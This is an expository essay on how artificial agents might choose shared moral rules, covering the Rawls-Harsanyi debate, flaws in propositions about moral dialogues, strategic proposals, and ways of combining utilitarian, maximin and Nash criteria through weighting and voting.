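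If the observer can compare levels but not gains, anyone may stretch or squeeze the scale, as long as everyone's numbers change in the same way and keep their order. Suppose we switch from T1 to another imaginary theory, (2, 2, 3). Agent 1 is indifferent, agent 2 gains 2 and agent 3 loses 3. If we relabel the levels 0, 2, 3 and 6 as 0, 8, 9 and 10, the theories become (8, 0, 10) and (8, 8, 9), so agent 2 gains 8 and agent 3 loses only 1. The rule must rank the two theories as before, so the size of the gains and losses can't matter. When two agents' interests conflict like this and one agent is worse off than the other under both theories, the worse-off agent must either always win or never win.

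Always favouring the worse-off individual gives leximin, by an argument that d'Aspremont and Gevers take from the economist Peter Hammond. Always favouring the better-off individual gives leximax, which minimal equity excludes. The five conditions, together with comparisons of levels, therefore leave only leximin.

d'Aspremont and Gevers suspect that an observer who can make one kind of comparison can make the other with little extra effort, so they do not conclude that a society should choose its criterion by working out which comparisons it can make. When both kinds are available, neither proof applies, and utilitarianism and leximin are both admissible. d'Aspremont and Gevers left open which other rules are admissible. The axioms show what information each criterion ignores, but somebody still has to argue that ignoring it is right.

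### What would impartial choosers pick?

The best-known argument of that kind concerns an imaginary choice. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes an "original position" in which people choose the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance. They are rational and want to advance their own interests, but they don't know their talents, social position or what they value. Principles are just if people would agree to them under these conditions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) accepts this test and points out that he had used much the same device in 1953 and 1955. He and Rawls disagree about which principles people would choose.

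Harsanyi argues that each chooser should assume an equal chance, 1/n, of turning out to be any of the society's n members, and should then maximise expected utility. The value of a theory T to such a chooser is

(1/n) U₁(T) + … + (1/n) Uₙ(T),

which is the average utility. In the tax example, that is 8/3 for T1, 7/3 for T3 and 2 for T2. The average and the total can favour different theories only when the number of agents can change, as it can in a society of programs that make copies of themselves. Rawls points out that maximising the total can require a population to grow indefinitely, however low the average falls, as long as it falls slowly enough.

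Rawls goes through this derivation and finds no mistake in the algebra. His choosers would instead prefer two principles. The first secures equal basic liberties. The second governs economic and social inequalities and includes the difference principle, which requires them to benefit the least advantaged. He compares this choice to the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which tells a person to take the option whose worst outcome is best. He does not recommend the rule in general, but thinks three features of a situation make it plausible: the chooser has no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and would find some outcomes of the other options hardly acceptable. He holds that the original position has all three to a high degree.

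Rawls grants that if the choosers must use probabilities without any evidence, equal ones are reasonable. But he thinks they should discount probabilities that rest on ignorance alone, particularly in a decision so important that they have to justify it to their descendants. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between receiving $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are treating a win as at least 50% likely, whether or not you think in numbers. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin acts as if they were almost certain to end up worst off, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that. He adds that the descendants of everyone except the worst off would have grounds to complain about a maximin choice.

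The betting argument shows at most that consistent choosers act on some probabilities, not that these must be equal. Harsanyi also defends equal probabilities on the ground that a moral judgement should give everyone's interests the same weight, but this is a moral premise rather than a rule of rational choice. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, accordingly attributes the disagreement to moral ideals, not to a technical error about decisions. On his account, Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality.

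To reach maximin, Rawls also needs his other two features, because doing without probabilities leaves other criteria open. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists several for decisions under ignorance, including minimax regret. This criterion compares how far each option could fall short of the best available result and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the tax example, the best available results for the three agents are 3, 3 and 6. The largest shortfall is 3 under T1, 4 under T2 and 5 under T3, so minimax regret picks T1, as the utilitarian criterion does.

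Agents sometimes do have equal chances of ending up in each position. Rawls discusses an argument by the economist Francis Edgeworth that, over many decisions, a policy of maximising utility will probably serve each person best. He objects that the argument works only if the decisions are small and independent and people move between social positions at random. Removing a tariff on food, for example, can permanently change the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers. Self-driving cars at a junction may come close to Edgeworth's conditions, since a car on the favoured road today may be on the other road tomorrow, whereas the low-income agent in the tax example has no such prospect of changing position.

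**Gains above the minimum.** If a chooser cares little about anything above a decent minimum and dreads anything below it, an accurate utility function should rise steeply up to the minimum and hardly at all beyond it. Maximising expected utility would then give nearly the same answer as maximin. This supports Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives reasonable advice only when it largely agrees with expected utility.

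Suppose the numbers in the tax example were incomes, and a very cautious chooser valued an income of x at −1/x. T2 would then have a total value of −1.5 and T3 about −1.67, while T1, which leaves agent 2 with nothing, would be infinitely bad. A cautious utilitarian would therefore choose T2, which is also the maximin choice. Rawls similarly writes that if people are averse enough to risk, the average principle may come so close to the difference principle for economic benefits that the difference principle is preferable because it is simpler.

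Harsanyi relies on utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles, a method developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He reports Rawls's objection that such utilities mainly express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance, and replies that they show how much people want things. If somebody pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, we can infer that they value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. But this inference assumes that people gamble only because of how much they want the prizes. If a person also enjoys or fears gambling, the method counts that attitude as part of how much they want the prizes.

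Calculating the average also requires comparing utility between people, and Rawls has doubts about such comparisons. Harsanyi argues that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If I had your biological inheritance and life history, he reasons, I would have your utility function, so comparing your welfare with mine means comparing two conditions I might be in myself. He says we make such judgements whenever we decide which friend needs our time more.

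This argument doesn't carry over easily to software. Two programs from competing companies need not follow the same psychological laws, and their internal scores may share nothing except being numbers. If the agents act for people, Harsanyi's reasoning can apply to those people, but the agents' scores then have to track their users' welfare on a common scale.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples and Rawls's reply

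Harsanyi also objects to the decisions maximin would lead to. For example, someone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. Or suppose you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but you can get to Chicago in time only by plane. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a crash, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however small the risk and however good the job.

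Rawls raises a similar difficulty himself. Depending on the circumstances, one option yields 0 or n, and another yields 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second option for every n, because 1/n is more than 0. At n = 1,000, this choice gives up a possible 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001.

These examples concern one person facing a risk. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that the maximin criterion for distributing goods and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he formulates his reasons for the criterion so that they do not depend on the rule. The job example therefore counts only against maximin as a general rule of choice, and Rawls had already rejected maximin as such a rule.

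Harsanyi's other examples concern distribution. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to B, the less fortunate of the two, which he considers plainly wrong. But the maximin criterion for choosing theories compares outcomes, and whoever goes without the drug dies now. If that is equally bad for both patients, the two options tie, and leximin then favours A, because a long life is better than a few months. The example works only if B would be worse off dying now than A would be.

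A second case avoids this problem. A society can use spare resources either to teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person who longs to learn it, or to train a person with a severe mental disability, who would gain very little from it, perhaps the ability to tie shoelaces. In this example, the gifted person and the disabled person have utilities of 10 and 1 if the society teaches the mathematics, and 5 and 1.1 if it provides the training. The disabled person is worse off either way, so maximin and leximin both rank the training higher. They would do so however small the disabled person's gain and however many others had to give up their education.

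Harsanyi reports that Rawls defends such priority with Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. On this view, denying someone resources because others would benefit more treats that person as a means. Harsanyi answers that nobody is using the person's body, abilities or property. He adds that if refusing someone resources did count as treating them as a means, refusing the gifted student for the sake of a trivial benefit to someone else would be a worse case of it.

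In a postscript, Harsanyi quotes Rawls's 1974 reply: "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle." On this view, maximin applies to a society's basic institutions and not to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi thinks the reply fails because the same kind of choice arises on a large scale. A country has to decide whether its health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and this may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asks how many people a choice would have to affect before one moral principle gave way to another.

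Rawls has a better answer, which relies on his other principles. He considers the objection that, under the difference principle, whether the rich may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replies that the principle does not apply to such abstract possibilities. It works together with equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and he expects these, along with open competition, to keep large inequalities from lasting. Whether they would is an empirical question, but he at least explains why he does not test the principle on arbitrary numbers.

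Governatori and colleagues cannot give that reply, because they apply maximin to whatever utility vectors the agents' proposals produce. Their framework has no prior guarantee of liberties and no limit on how unequal the vectors may be, so their agents could face a choice between (2, 2, 2) and (1.99, 100, 100). The agents also know who they are when they make their proposals. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that they do not aim to reproduce Rawls's justification for maximin.

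Harsanyi rejects maximin as a basic moral principle but recommends it as an approximation in studies of taxation and income distribution, because it depends less on detailed comparisons of utility. On that view, a society of agents could reasonably use maximin to choose tax rules when it can tell who is worst off but cannot reliably measure how much each agent would gain or lose.

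## How a moral dialogue selects a theory

A criterion can rank only theories that someone has proposed. Governatori and colleagues therefore apply their criteria within a moral dialogue, a sequence of rounds in which agents propose theories and a choice function picks one from each round. They make several claims about where such dialogues end, but some are false, and each false claim has a counterexample that uses only two agents and small whole numbers.

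### The rounds of a dialogue

The current theory, Xₖ, is the one in force when round k begins, and Pₖ is the set of theories that agents propose in that round.

1. The dialogue starts from any theory X₁, such as the rules the society already follows.
2. In round k, some of the agents propose theories, which together form Pₖ.
3. The choice function picks a member of Pₖ, which becomes the next current theory, Xₖ₊₁.
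4. If nobody proposes anything, the dialogue ends and the current theory is final.

The choice function selects only from the theories proposed in each round, so the society can keep its current theory only if an agent proposes it again. Suppose a utilitarian society in the tax example has adopted T1, with a total of 8, and the only proposal in the next round is T2, with a total of 6. The society must adopt T2, and if the proposals then stop, it ends with a lower total than it had before.

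Governatori and colleagues rule this out in their main results by assuming that every current theory is among the proposals of its round. The last round of a dialogue that ends has no proposals, so the assumption must be meant only for the earlier rounds. It would be simpler to keep the current theory as a candidate automatically and end the dialogue when nobody proposes an alternative.

### The four choice functions

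The utilitarian, Pareto and maximin choice functions each pick a theory that is optimal in Pₖ by the criterion of the same name. The "impartial" choice function picks a proposal at random, with an equal chance for each.

Governatori and colleagues offer the random draw as a basis for modelling an idea they find in Rawls, that norms are justified if impartial people choosing the rules of their society would select them. But Rawls's choosers compare principles without knowing who they will be, whereas a random draw involves no comparison. A theory that is worse for every agent than another proposal is therefore as likely to be drawn as that proposal.

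A random draw can also break ties under the other criteria. Ties may be rare when totals are compared, but they are common under the Pareto criterion. In the tax example, all three proposals are Pareto optimal, so a draw would give each a chance of one third. Ties become more likely as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent is equally likely to prefer either of two theories, independently of the others. One theory is a Pareto improvement on the other only if all n agents prefer the same one, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1/4 for three agents and 1/512 for ten. When agents' interests vary this much, a Pareto choice with random tie-breaking is close to a plain lottery.

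### Where utilitarian and maximin dialogues end

If the current theory stays among the proposals, a utilitarian dialogue provably ends at a theory with the largest total of all those proposed in any round.

Since Xₖ is in Pₖ, and Xₖ₊₁ has the largest total in Pₖ, we have U₀(Xₖ₊₁) ≥ U₀(Xₖ). The total therefore never falls from one round to the next. Now let T be any theory that an agent proposed in round k, and let X_K be the final theory. Then

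U₀(X_K) ≥ U₀(Xₖ₊₁) ≥ U₀(T).

The same proof works for maximin if we replace each total with the utility of the worst-off agent. It works for any criterion that ranks all theories on a single scale, including leximin.

So agents can put forward the same theories in any order, over any number of rounds, and reach the same total or minimum. Only the outcome of ties can differ. Economists call this kind of property path independence, which means that choosing among the winners of separate batches gives the same result as choosing from everything at once. *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice* (Plott, 1973) gives several sets of axioms for it.

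### A Pareto dialogue can leave everyone worse off

Governatori and colleagues make the same claim for the Pareto choice function in their Proposition 4, without proof. The following dialogue between two agents is a counterexample. The theories have utilities A = (3, 3), B = (0, 4) and C = (2, 2).

| Round | Current theory | Proposals | Pareto optimal in the round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
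| 1 | A | A, B | A, B | B |
| 2 | B | B, C | B, C | C |
| 3 | C | none | | C is final |

In round 1, moving from A to B helps agent 2 and hurts agent 1, so both theories are Pareto optimal and the choice function may pick B. In round 2, moving from B to C helps agent 1 and hurts agent 2, so the function may pick C. The current theory was among the candidates in both rounds, as the proposition requires. Yet each agent falls from 3 to 2, so both would be better off with A, which an agent proposed in round 1. If ties are broken at random, the probability of this outcome is 1/4.

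The earlier proof fails because the Pareto criterion leaves some pairs of theories unranked. By this criterion, B is not worse than A, and C is not worse than B, but C is worse than A. This would be impossible if the theories were ranked on a single scale. The dialogue may also cycle. If an agent proposes A again when C is the current theory, the society must return to A, and the same steps can repeat.

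Designers of optimisation software have faced the same problem. In *Multi-Objective Archiving*, Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao (2023) review programs that search for good compromises between several objectives while storing a limited number of solutions. When neither of two solutions is better on all counts, many programs discard the one that has more close neighbours. A new solution can therefore replace an old one and later be replaced by a third that is worse than the old one by the Pareto criterion. Li and colleagues report that on some test problems, most of the final solutions of three well-known programs were worse in this sense than solutions the search had already generated. If we treat each agent's utility as an objective, a Pareto dialogue is a search that stores only one solution.

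### Accepting only Pareto improvements

One fix is to let the society replace its current theory only with a Pareto improvement. If a round contains any such improvements, the society adopts one that is also Pareto optimal in that round. In the example, it rejects both B and C and ends at A.

The final theory is always Pareto optimal among all the theories proposed. Suppose some theory T proposed in round k were a Pareto improvement on it. After round k, the society only kept its current theory or improved on it, so the final theory is at least as good for every agent as Xₖ₊₁. T would then also be a Pareto improvement on Xₖ₊₁. But Xₖ₊₁ was Pareto optimal in round k, since the society either chose it from the optimal proposals or kept it because no proposal improved on it. So there is no such T.

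The society can't accept just any improvement. Suppose the current theory gives two agents (1, 1) and the proposals include (2, 2) and (3, 3). If the society accepts (2, 2) and nobody proposes (3, 3) again, it ends up with a theory that is worse for both agents than one already proposed.

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) don't need this extra condition in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, which studies agents who exchange indivisible goods and accept only deals that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Every such deal raises total utility and there are finitely many allocations, so the deals must eventually stop. The last allocation must be Pareto optimal, because otherwise another acceptable deal would exist. This argument works because an allocation that the agents pass over remains available, whereas in a moral dialogue a proposal lapses at the end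 of its round.

Accepting only Pareto improvements gives every agent a veto, but compensation can weaken that veto. Endriss and colleagues prove that if agents can pay one another, payments can make any deal that raises total utility leave everyone better off. For example, each agent can pay or receive the amount that leaves it with an equal share of the total gain.

For example, moving from T0 to T1 raises the total by 3, so each of the three agents can end up 1 unit ahead. Agents 1 and 2 each lose 1 from the new rules and receive 2 in compensation. Agent 3 gains 5 and pays 4. The result is (4, 2, 2), compared with (3, 1, 1) under T0.

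But this calculation assumes that a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to every agent. Endriss and colleagues also question the assumption that agents always have enough money to pay, and here the agent with a low income has to pay. It would hand over most of what it gains from the new rules, half of it to a tax evader to compensate for the end of evasion. Everyone would be better off, but few people would call these payments fair.

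### Keeping earlier proposals on the table

The other repair is to keep every proposal, so that each round before the last contains all the theories from earlier rounds. The final theory is then Pareto optimal among everything the agents have proposed, as Proposition 4 claims. In the example, round 2 now contains A, B and C, and the choice function can no longer pick C because A is better for both agents.

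It may still pick B, which leaves agent 1 with nothing. This repair does not stop agents from ending up worse off than at the start. The society can also choose a theory far from its original rules, a choice the veto often prevents.

Storing every proposal can take a lot of memory, and Li and colleagues note that unlimited storage is often impractical in optimisation. A dialogue can safely discard a theory when another stored theory is a Pareto improvement on it, since the better theory rules out everything the discarded one would have. With many agents, though, Pareto improvements may be so rare that this saves little space.

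### A maximin dialogue can lower the total

If the current theory always remains an option in a maximin dialogue, and at least one step is a maximin improvement, meaning that it raises the lowest utility, then the final theory has a higher lowest utility than the initial one. Governatori and colleagues claim in Proposition 9 that the total utility is also larger, but this does not follow. For example, if the initial theory gives (9, 1), an agent proposes (2, 2), and the proposals then stop, the society must switch because the lowest utility rises from 1 to 2, even though the total falls from 10 to 4.

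Their Proposition 6 is a similar claim about the total for Pareto dialogues that include at least one Pareto improvement. We can refute it by adding a theory D = (2, 3) to the earlier example. If an agent proposes D alongside C in round 3, the society must accept D as a Pareto improvement. The final total is then 5, below the initial total of 6.

The inequality in Definition 23, which defines a maximin improvement, is also reversed. As printed, T* is a maximin improvement on T if T has the higher minimum, so (9, 1) would count as an improvement on (2, 2). This must be a misprint, like the reversed signs in the definition of a Pareto improvement. Taken literally, the definition would make Proposition 9 vacuously true, because the proposition would apply only to dialogues with a step that lowers the minimum, and a maximin dialogue that keeps the current theory as an option never takes such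 a step.

### Finding theories to propose

Even the sound results guarantee only that the dialogue selects the best theory the agents proposed. Governatori and colleagues note that a program could score every possible theory built from a given set of rules, but that this would be inefficient. They leave search strategies to future work.

A dialogue in which agents may change only one rule per round can get stuck at a theory that changing several rules at once would improve. Endriss and colleagues give an example of a similar problem in allocating goods. Agent 1 holds two goods, which are worth 7 to it together, and agent 2 holds nothing. Both goods together would be worth 8 to agent 2, but transferring only the first lowers the total value to 6, and transferring only the second lowers it to 5. Agents who move one good at a time and accept only increases in the total therefore never reach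 8.

Finding the right proposals may also take a very long time. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (2011) constructs sequences of deals that reach a Pareto or maximin optimum only after a number of deals that grows exponentially with the number of goods. These are worst cases, so typical negotiations may be much shorter.

*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) models the search for proposals as bargaining. In each round, two randomly selected agents negotiate, and the current outcome stands if they fail to agree. The model assumes they settle on the outcome with the largest Nash product, which then becomes the current outcome for the next pair. In the paper's example, a university asks people how to spend money on its campus, and they answer "new gym", "new library" or "new student center". By negotiating, they might arrive at a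 package nobody had listed, such as new gym equipment, better dining and scholarships.

Fain and colleagues prove their strongest results for outcomes that form a median graph, a network in which, for any three points, exactly one point lies on shortest paths between all three pairs. Theories built from a fixed list of optional rules form such a network if we connect theories that differ in one rule. The median of three theories contains every rule that at least two of them contain. Fain and colleagues show that bargaining leads to the median of the two agents' favourite outcomes and the current one, so a pair bargaining over these theories changes a rule exactly when both agents want it changed.

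They measure an outcome by its total distance from all the agents' favourites. The expected total is at most about 1.208 times the smallest possible after many rounds, and below 1.22 times after nine, however many agents there are. No procedure that can only pick some agent's favourite can guarantee a total below twice the minimum. A moral dialogue in which every agent only proposes its favourite theory could therefore miss much better compromises.

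The bargaining model makes strong assumptions, though. If an agent's loss depends only on how many rules differ from its favourite theory, every rule must matter equally to that agent, and rules cannot interact. For example, regular audits and a ban on tax evasion may be worth far more together than separately, but the model cannot represent this.

### Strategic proposals

Governatori and colleagues say only that "some agents" propose theories. Their definitions neither give every agent the right to propose a theory nor limit how many each may propose. Both can affect the result. In the tax example, if agent 3 is not allowed to speak and nobody else proposes T1, the utilitarian choice is the amnesty instead.

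Allowing unlimited proposals creates two problems when the choice function draws lots. First, agents can improve their odds by submitting duplicates. Suppose agent 2 submits nine versions of the amnesty that differ only in wording, while the others submit T1 and T2 once each. Some version of the amnesty then wins with a probability of 9/11, both under the impartial choice function and under a Pareto choice with random tie-breaking. Second, an agent that dislikes the result can propose its favourite again to force another draw. Since the dialogue ends only when nobody makes a proposal, two agents that keep doing this could prolong it forever. Under the utilitarian criterion, extra copies of the amnesty do not change the result, because T1 still has a larger total.

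Strategic thinking can also help a dialogue. Agent 3 would gain most from T1, but proposing T1 under maximin gains it nothing, because T1 leaves agent 2 with 0 and loses to the current rules. Agent 3 does better to propose T2, which improves its own position from 1 to 2 and has the highest minimum.

### False reports of utility

A society could limit how far agents can exaggerate their gains under the utilitarian criterion by rescaling each agent's reports so that its worst theory counts as 0 and its best as 1. Tripling every number would then have no effect. But in the tax example, the totals for T0, T1, T2 and T3 become about 1.33, 1, 0.87 and 2, so the amnesty (T3) wins even if everyone is honest. Rescaling treats the 1 unit at stake for agent 1 as equal to the 5 units at stake for agent 3, which removes the differences in stakes that made T1 the utilitarian choice.

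Requiring Pareto improvements doesn't solve the problem either, because agents can misuse their vetoes. Suppose the current theory gives (1, 1) and the proposals are (2, 4) and (4, 2). Agent 1 can claim that the first proposal would leave it with 0, so only the second counts as an improvement. If agent 2 likewise claims that the second would leave it with 0, the society rejects both and stays at (1, 1). Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that agents may understate their interest in a deal to get better terms, but their results assume that this never prevents a mutually beneficial deal.

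In the model of Fain and colleagues, agents on a median graph have no incentive to lie as long as the others are honest. Each agent reports only its favourite outcome, so it can't exaggerate how much is at stake. With optional rules, lying about one rule can change the immediate result only for that rule, and only in the direction the agent does not want. Fain and colleagues prove that honesty remains an equilibrium over all the rounds. This result depends on the same restrictive assumptions about preferences as their other results on median graphs, so it does not carry over to arbitrary utility vectors.

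### Compliance after the dialogue

When the dialogue ends, the society has a theory but no means of making anyone follow it. Governatori and colleagues suggest that agents would then need to judge whether others comply. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues write in *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (2017) that an agent should also be able to justify its decisions to others, judge them by the society's collective ethics, and decide what to do when that ethics conflicts with its own.

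Expected violations can also distort the dialogue. An agent that plans to evade a tax may support a high rate because it expects the others to pay. If the scores are based on full compliance, they do not reflect this plan, and the society may choose a theory that never produces the expected benefits.

### Dialogue, games and moral discovery

A game theorist would start from what the agents want and work out which proposals each would make, given what it expects the others to do. Governatori and colleagues avoid this because they are interested in principles rather than moves. They accept, however, that their dialogues may mirror such games. The proofs for the utilitarian and maximin dialogues therefore hold whatever the agents' motives, provided the scores are correct. But the proofs can't be used to predict which theories the agents will put forward.

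In the framework of Governatori and colleagues, there are no independent moral facts for the agents to discover, and the theory that results from a moral dialogue counts as morally justified. As future work, they propose to add the philosophical idea of an ideal observer, by which a moral judgement is well founded if fully informed agents would accept it on the basis of rational arguments. They hope to prove that this is equivalent to a choice of rules by infinitely many agents who know everything. Agents with limited knowledge could then fall short of that standard.

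The agents choose between theories by comparing fixed numbers, so they never persuade one another. They don't argue about the criterion either, because the designer sets it before the first round. In the tax example, whoever installs the choice function has in effect decided between T1 and T2 before any agent makes a proposal.

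## Combining criteria when agents disagree about them

A society of agents can combine several criteria instead of accepting a single one from its designer. If some agents want the largest total and others want to protect the worst-off agent, the society could blend both criteria into one score, let the agents vote, or treat the disagreement as uncertainty about which criterion is right. In the tax example, these methods often select different theories, and each requires a further choice, such as a weight or a zero point, that can determine the result.

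### Weighted mixes

The simplest blend is a weighted average of the total and the lowest utility. A total over three agents is naturally larger than one agent's utility, so we multiply the lowest utility by three. The score of a theory T is then

w × U₀(T) + (1 − w) × 3 × min Uᵢ(T),

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the total. The three proposals have these scores:

- T1 (higher taxes, severe punishment, subsidies): 8w
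- T2 (higher taxes, subsidies, shorter prison terms): 6
- T3 (the amnesty): 3 + 4w

T2 wins if w is below 0.75, and T1 wins if it is above. At exactly 0.75, all three tie with a score of 6. T3 never wins alone, even though both criteria rank it second.

This is because moving from T1 to T3 lowers the total by 1 and raises the minimum by 1, and moving from T3 to T2 does the same again. A weighted average trades total for minimum at a fixed rate, so if the first move is worth making, the second is too. Multiplying the minimum by a different number changes when the moves become worthwhile but doesn't help T3. If agents 1 and 2 had 2.9 each under T3 instead of 3, T3 would not even tie for first.

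A society that uses such a mix can therefore jump from one extreme to the other when w rises from 0.74 to 0.76. This is awkward if the society mixed the criteria to find a compromise.

### Power means and the Nash product

Instead of mixing two finished scores, we can change how we combine the individual utilities. The power mean with exponent p is

Mₚ(T) = ((U₁(T)ᵖ + … + Uₙ(T)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, so it ranks theories as the utilitarian criterion does. Lower exponents give more weight to low utilities. As p approaches 0, the power mean approaches the nth root of the product of the utilities, so in the limit it ranks theories by the Nash product. As p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility, which is the maximin score.

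*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) presents the same family using a degree of inequality aversion, α = 1 − p, and credits it to the economist Hervé Moulin. The printed formula omits a factor of 1/(1 − α), without which it would favour the lowest utilities whenever α is above 1.

| Exponent p | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 1.67 | 2.67 | 2 | 2.33 | T1 |
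| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 2 | 2.21 | T3 |
| 0 (Nash product) | 1.44 | 0 | 2 | 2.08 | T3 |
| −1 | 1.29 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | T2 |
| towards −∞ (maximin) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | T2 |

T3 wins for every exponent between about −0.28 and 0.76, so this family does have room for the middle option.

The Nash product is 9 for T3, 8 for T2 and 0 for T1. T1 scores 0 because agent 2's utility is 0, which no benefit to agent 3 can offset. But this ranking depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If we add 10 to every utility, the products become 1,920 for T1, 1,859 for T3 and 1,728 for T2, so T1 wins, as it does for any constant above about 4.85. Adding a constant to everyone's utilities doesn't change the utilitarian and maximin choices, but it can change the Nash choice because the product depends on the ratios between utilities. Adding 10 changes agent 2's utilities under T3 and T1 from 3 and 0 to 13 and 10,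 so the ratio between them falls from infinity to 1.3.

Zero therefore has to stand for the fallback, which is what each agent gets without an agreement. The obvious choice here is the current theory, T0, which gives the agents 3, 1 and 1. Measured from there, the gains are (−1, −1, 5) under T1, (−1, 1, 1) under T2 and (0, 2, 0) under T3. Their products are 5, −1 and 0, so picking the largest product would select T1, but only because its two losses multiply to a positive number. Bargaining theorists avoid this by excluding any option that leaves someone below the fallback. That removes T1 and T2, but T3 and T0 both have a product of 0, so the Nash product doesn't distinguish the amnesty from the current rules.

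### Voting on the theories

Agents who can't agree on a weight or an exponent could still vote. Suppose three agents vote on the proposals, one by the utilitarian criterion, one by maximin and one by the Nash product, rather than by their own interests. We can leave out T0, since T3 is a Pareto improvement on it.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | T1 | T3 | T2 |
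| Maximin | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Nash | T3 | T2 | T1 |

T3 beats T1 by two votes to one, because the maximin and Nash agents prefer it. It also beats T2 by two to one, with the votes of the utilitarian and Nash agents. T3 is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote. The vote selects the one proposal that the weighted mix could never select alone. But the result depends on who votes. If a second utilitarian replaces the Nash agent, T1 wins.

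A different set of voters may produce no winner. An example is the same maximin agent voting with one agent that minimises the largest shortfall (minimax regret) and another that uses the power mean with an exponent of 0.7.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | T1 | T2 | T3 |
| Maximin | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Power mean, p = 0.7 | T3 | T1 | T2 |

Now two of the three agents prefer T1 to T2, two prefer T2 to T3, and two prefer T3 to T1. This is a Condorcet cycle. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, point out three problems with such cycles. Consistent individuals produce an inconsistent majority, no outcome is stable, and the result may depend on the order of the votes. Here, whoever sets the order can get any of the three outcomes. If the agents first vote on T1 against T2 and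 then put the winner against T3, T3 wins. Starting with T2 against T3 leads to T1, and starting with T3 against T1 leads to T2.

### Arrow's theorem and single-peaked preferences

Replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule does not remove the difficulty. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that take every voter's ranking of at least three options and return a collective ranking. All rankings, including the collective one, must be complete and transitive, which means that they compare every pair of options and contain no cycles. For any finite group of two or more voters, no such rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

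- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank X against Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

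The theorem came up earlier as an obstacle to combining the interests of agents whose utilities nobody can compare. It also applies to combining moral criteria if we know only how each criterion ranks the theories. Majority voting meets the last three conditions, but the cycle above shows that it fails for some combinations of rankings.

One way out is to give up unrestricted domain and hope that the troublesome combinations do not arise. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls single-peaked preferences arguably the most famous restriction. Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options on a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Voters can have different favourites, but the same line must work for all of them.

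With three options and no ties, this only requires an option that nobody ranks last. The first vote meets this requirement because nobody ranks T3 last, and the theories can be placed along a line in the order T1, T3, T2. In the second vote, each theory comes last for somebody, so no order works.

The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority preferences contain no cycle, and the favourite of the median voter on the line is the Condorcet winner. In the first vote, the median voter is the Nash agent. List and colleagues add that single-peakedness makes it possible to protect the vote against strategic misreporting, to which methods that add up reported utilities are seriously vulnerable.

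In the tax example, agents that use power means have single-peaked preferences, whatever their exponents. An agent ranks T1 above T3 only if its exponent is above about 0.76, and T2 above T3 only if its exponent is below about −0.28, so it can't rank T3 last. Agents that use weighted mixes of the total and the minimum also have single-peaked preferences. The regret agent is an exception because it compares shortfalls instead of utilities.

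### Does deliberation make preferences more single-peaked?

Discussion might lead the regret agent to judge the options along the same dimension as the others. John Dryzek and Christian List suggested in 2003 that deliberation can make preferences more single-peaked, and List and colleagues tested the idea. People may reach "meta-agreement", meaning they agree on the dimension along which the options differ, even if they still disagree about which to choose.

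In their example, people discussing energy first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Then they learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind power is the cleanest and most expensive, so they all put the three options in the same order. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the others by their distance from it. In the tax example, agents that came to see their choice as a trade-off between the total and the position of the worst-off agent would all put T3 in the middle.

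The evidence comes from nine Deliberative Polls, which covered thirteen issues. In each poll, researchers interviewed a random sample of people, brought them together for a weekend of moderated discussions and questions to experts, and then interviewed them again. To measure how close the rankings were to being single-peaked, List and colleagues found the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one ordering of the options along a line. If no one ranks two options as equal, this share is at least 2/3 for three options and at least 1/3 for four.

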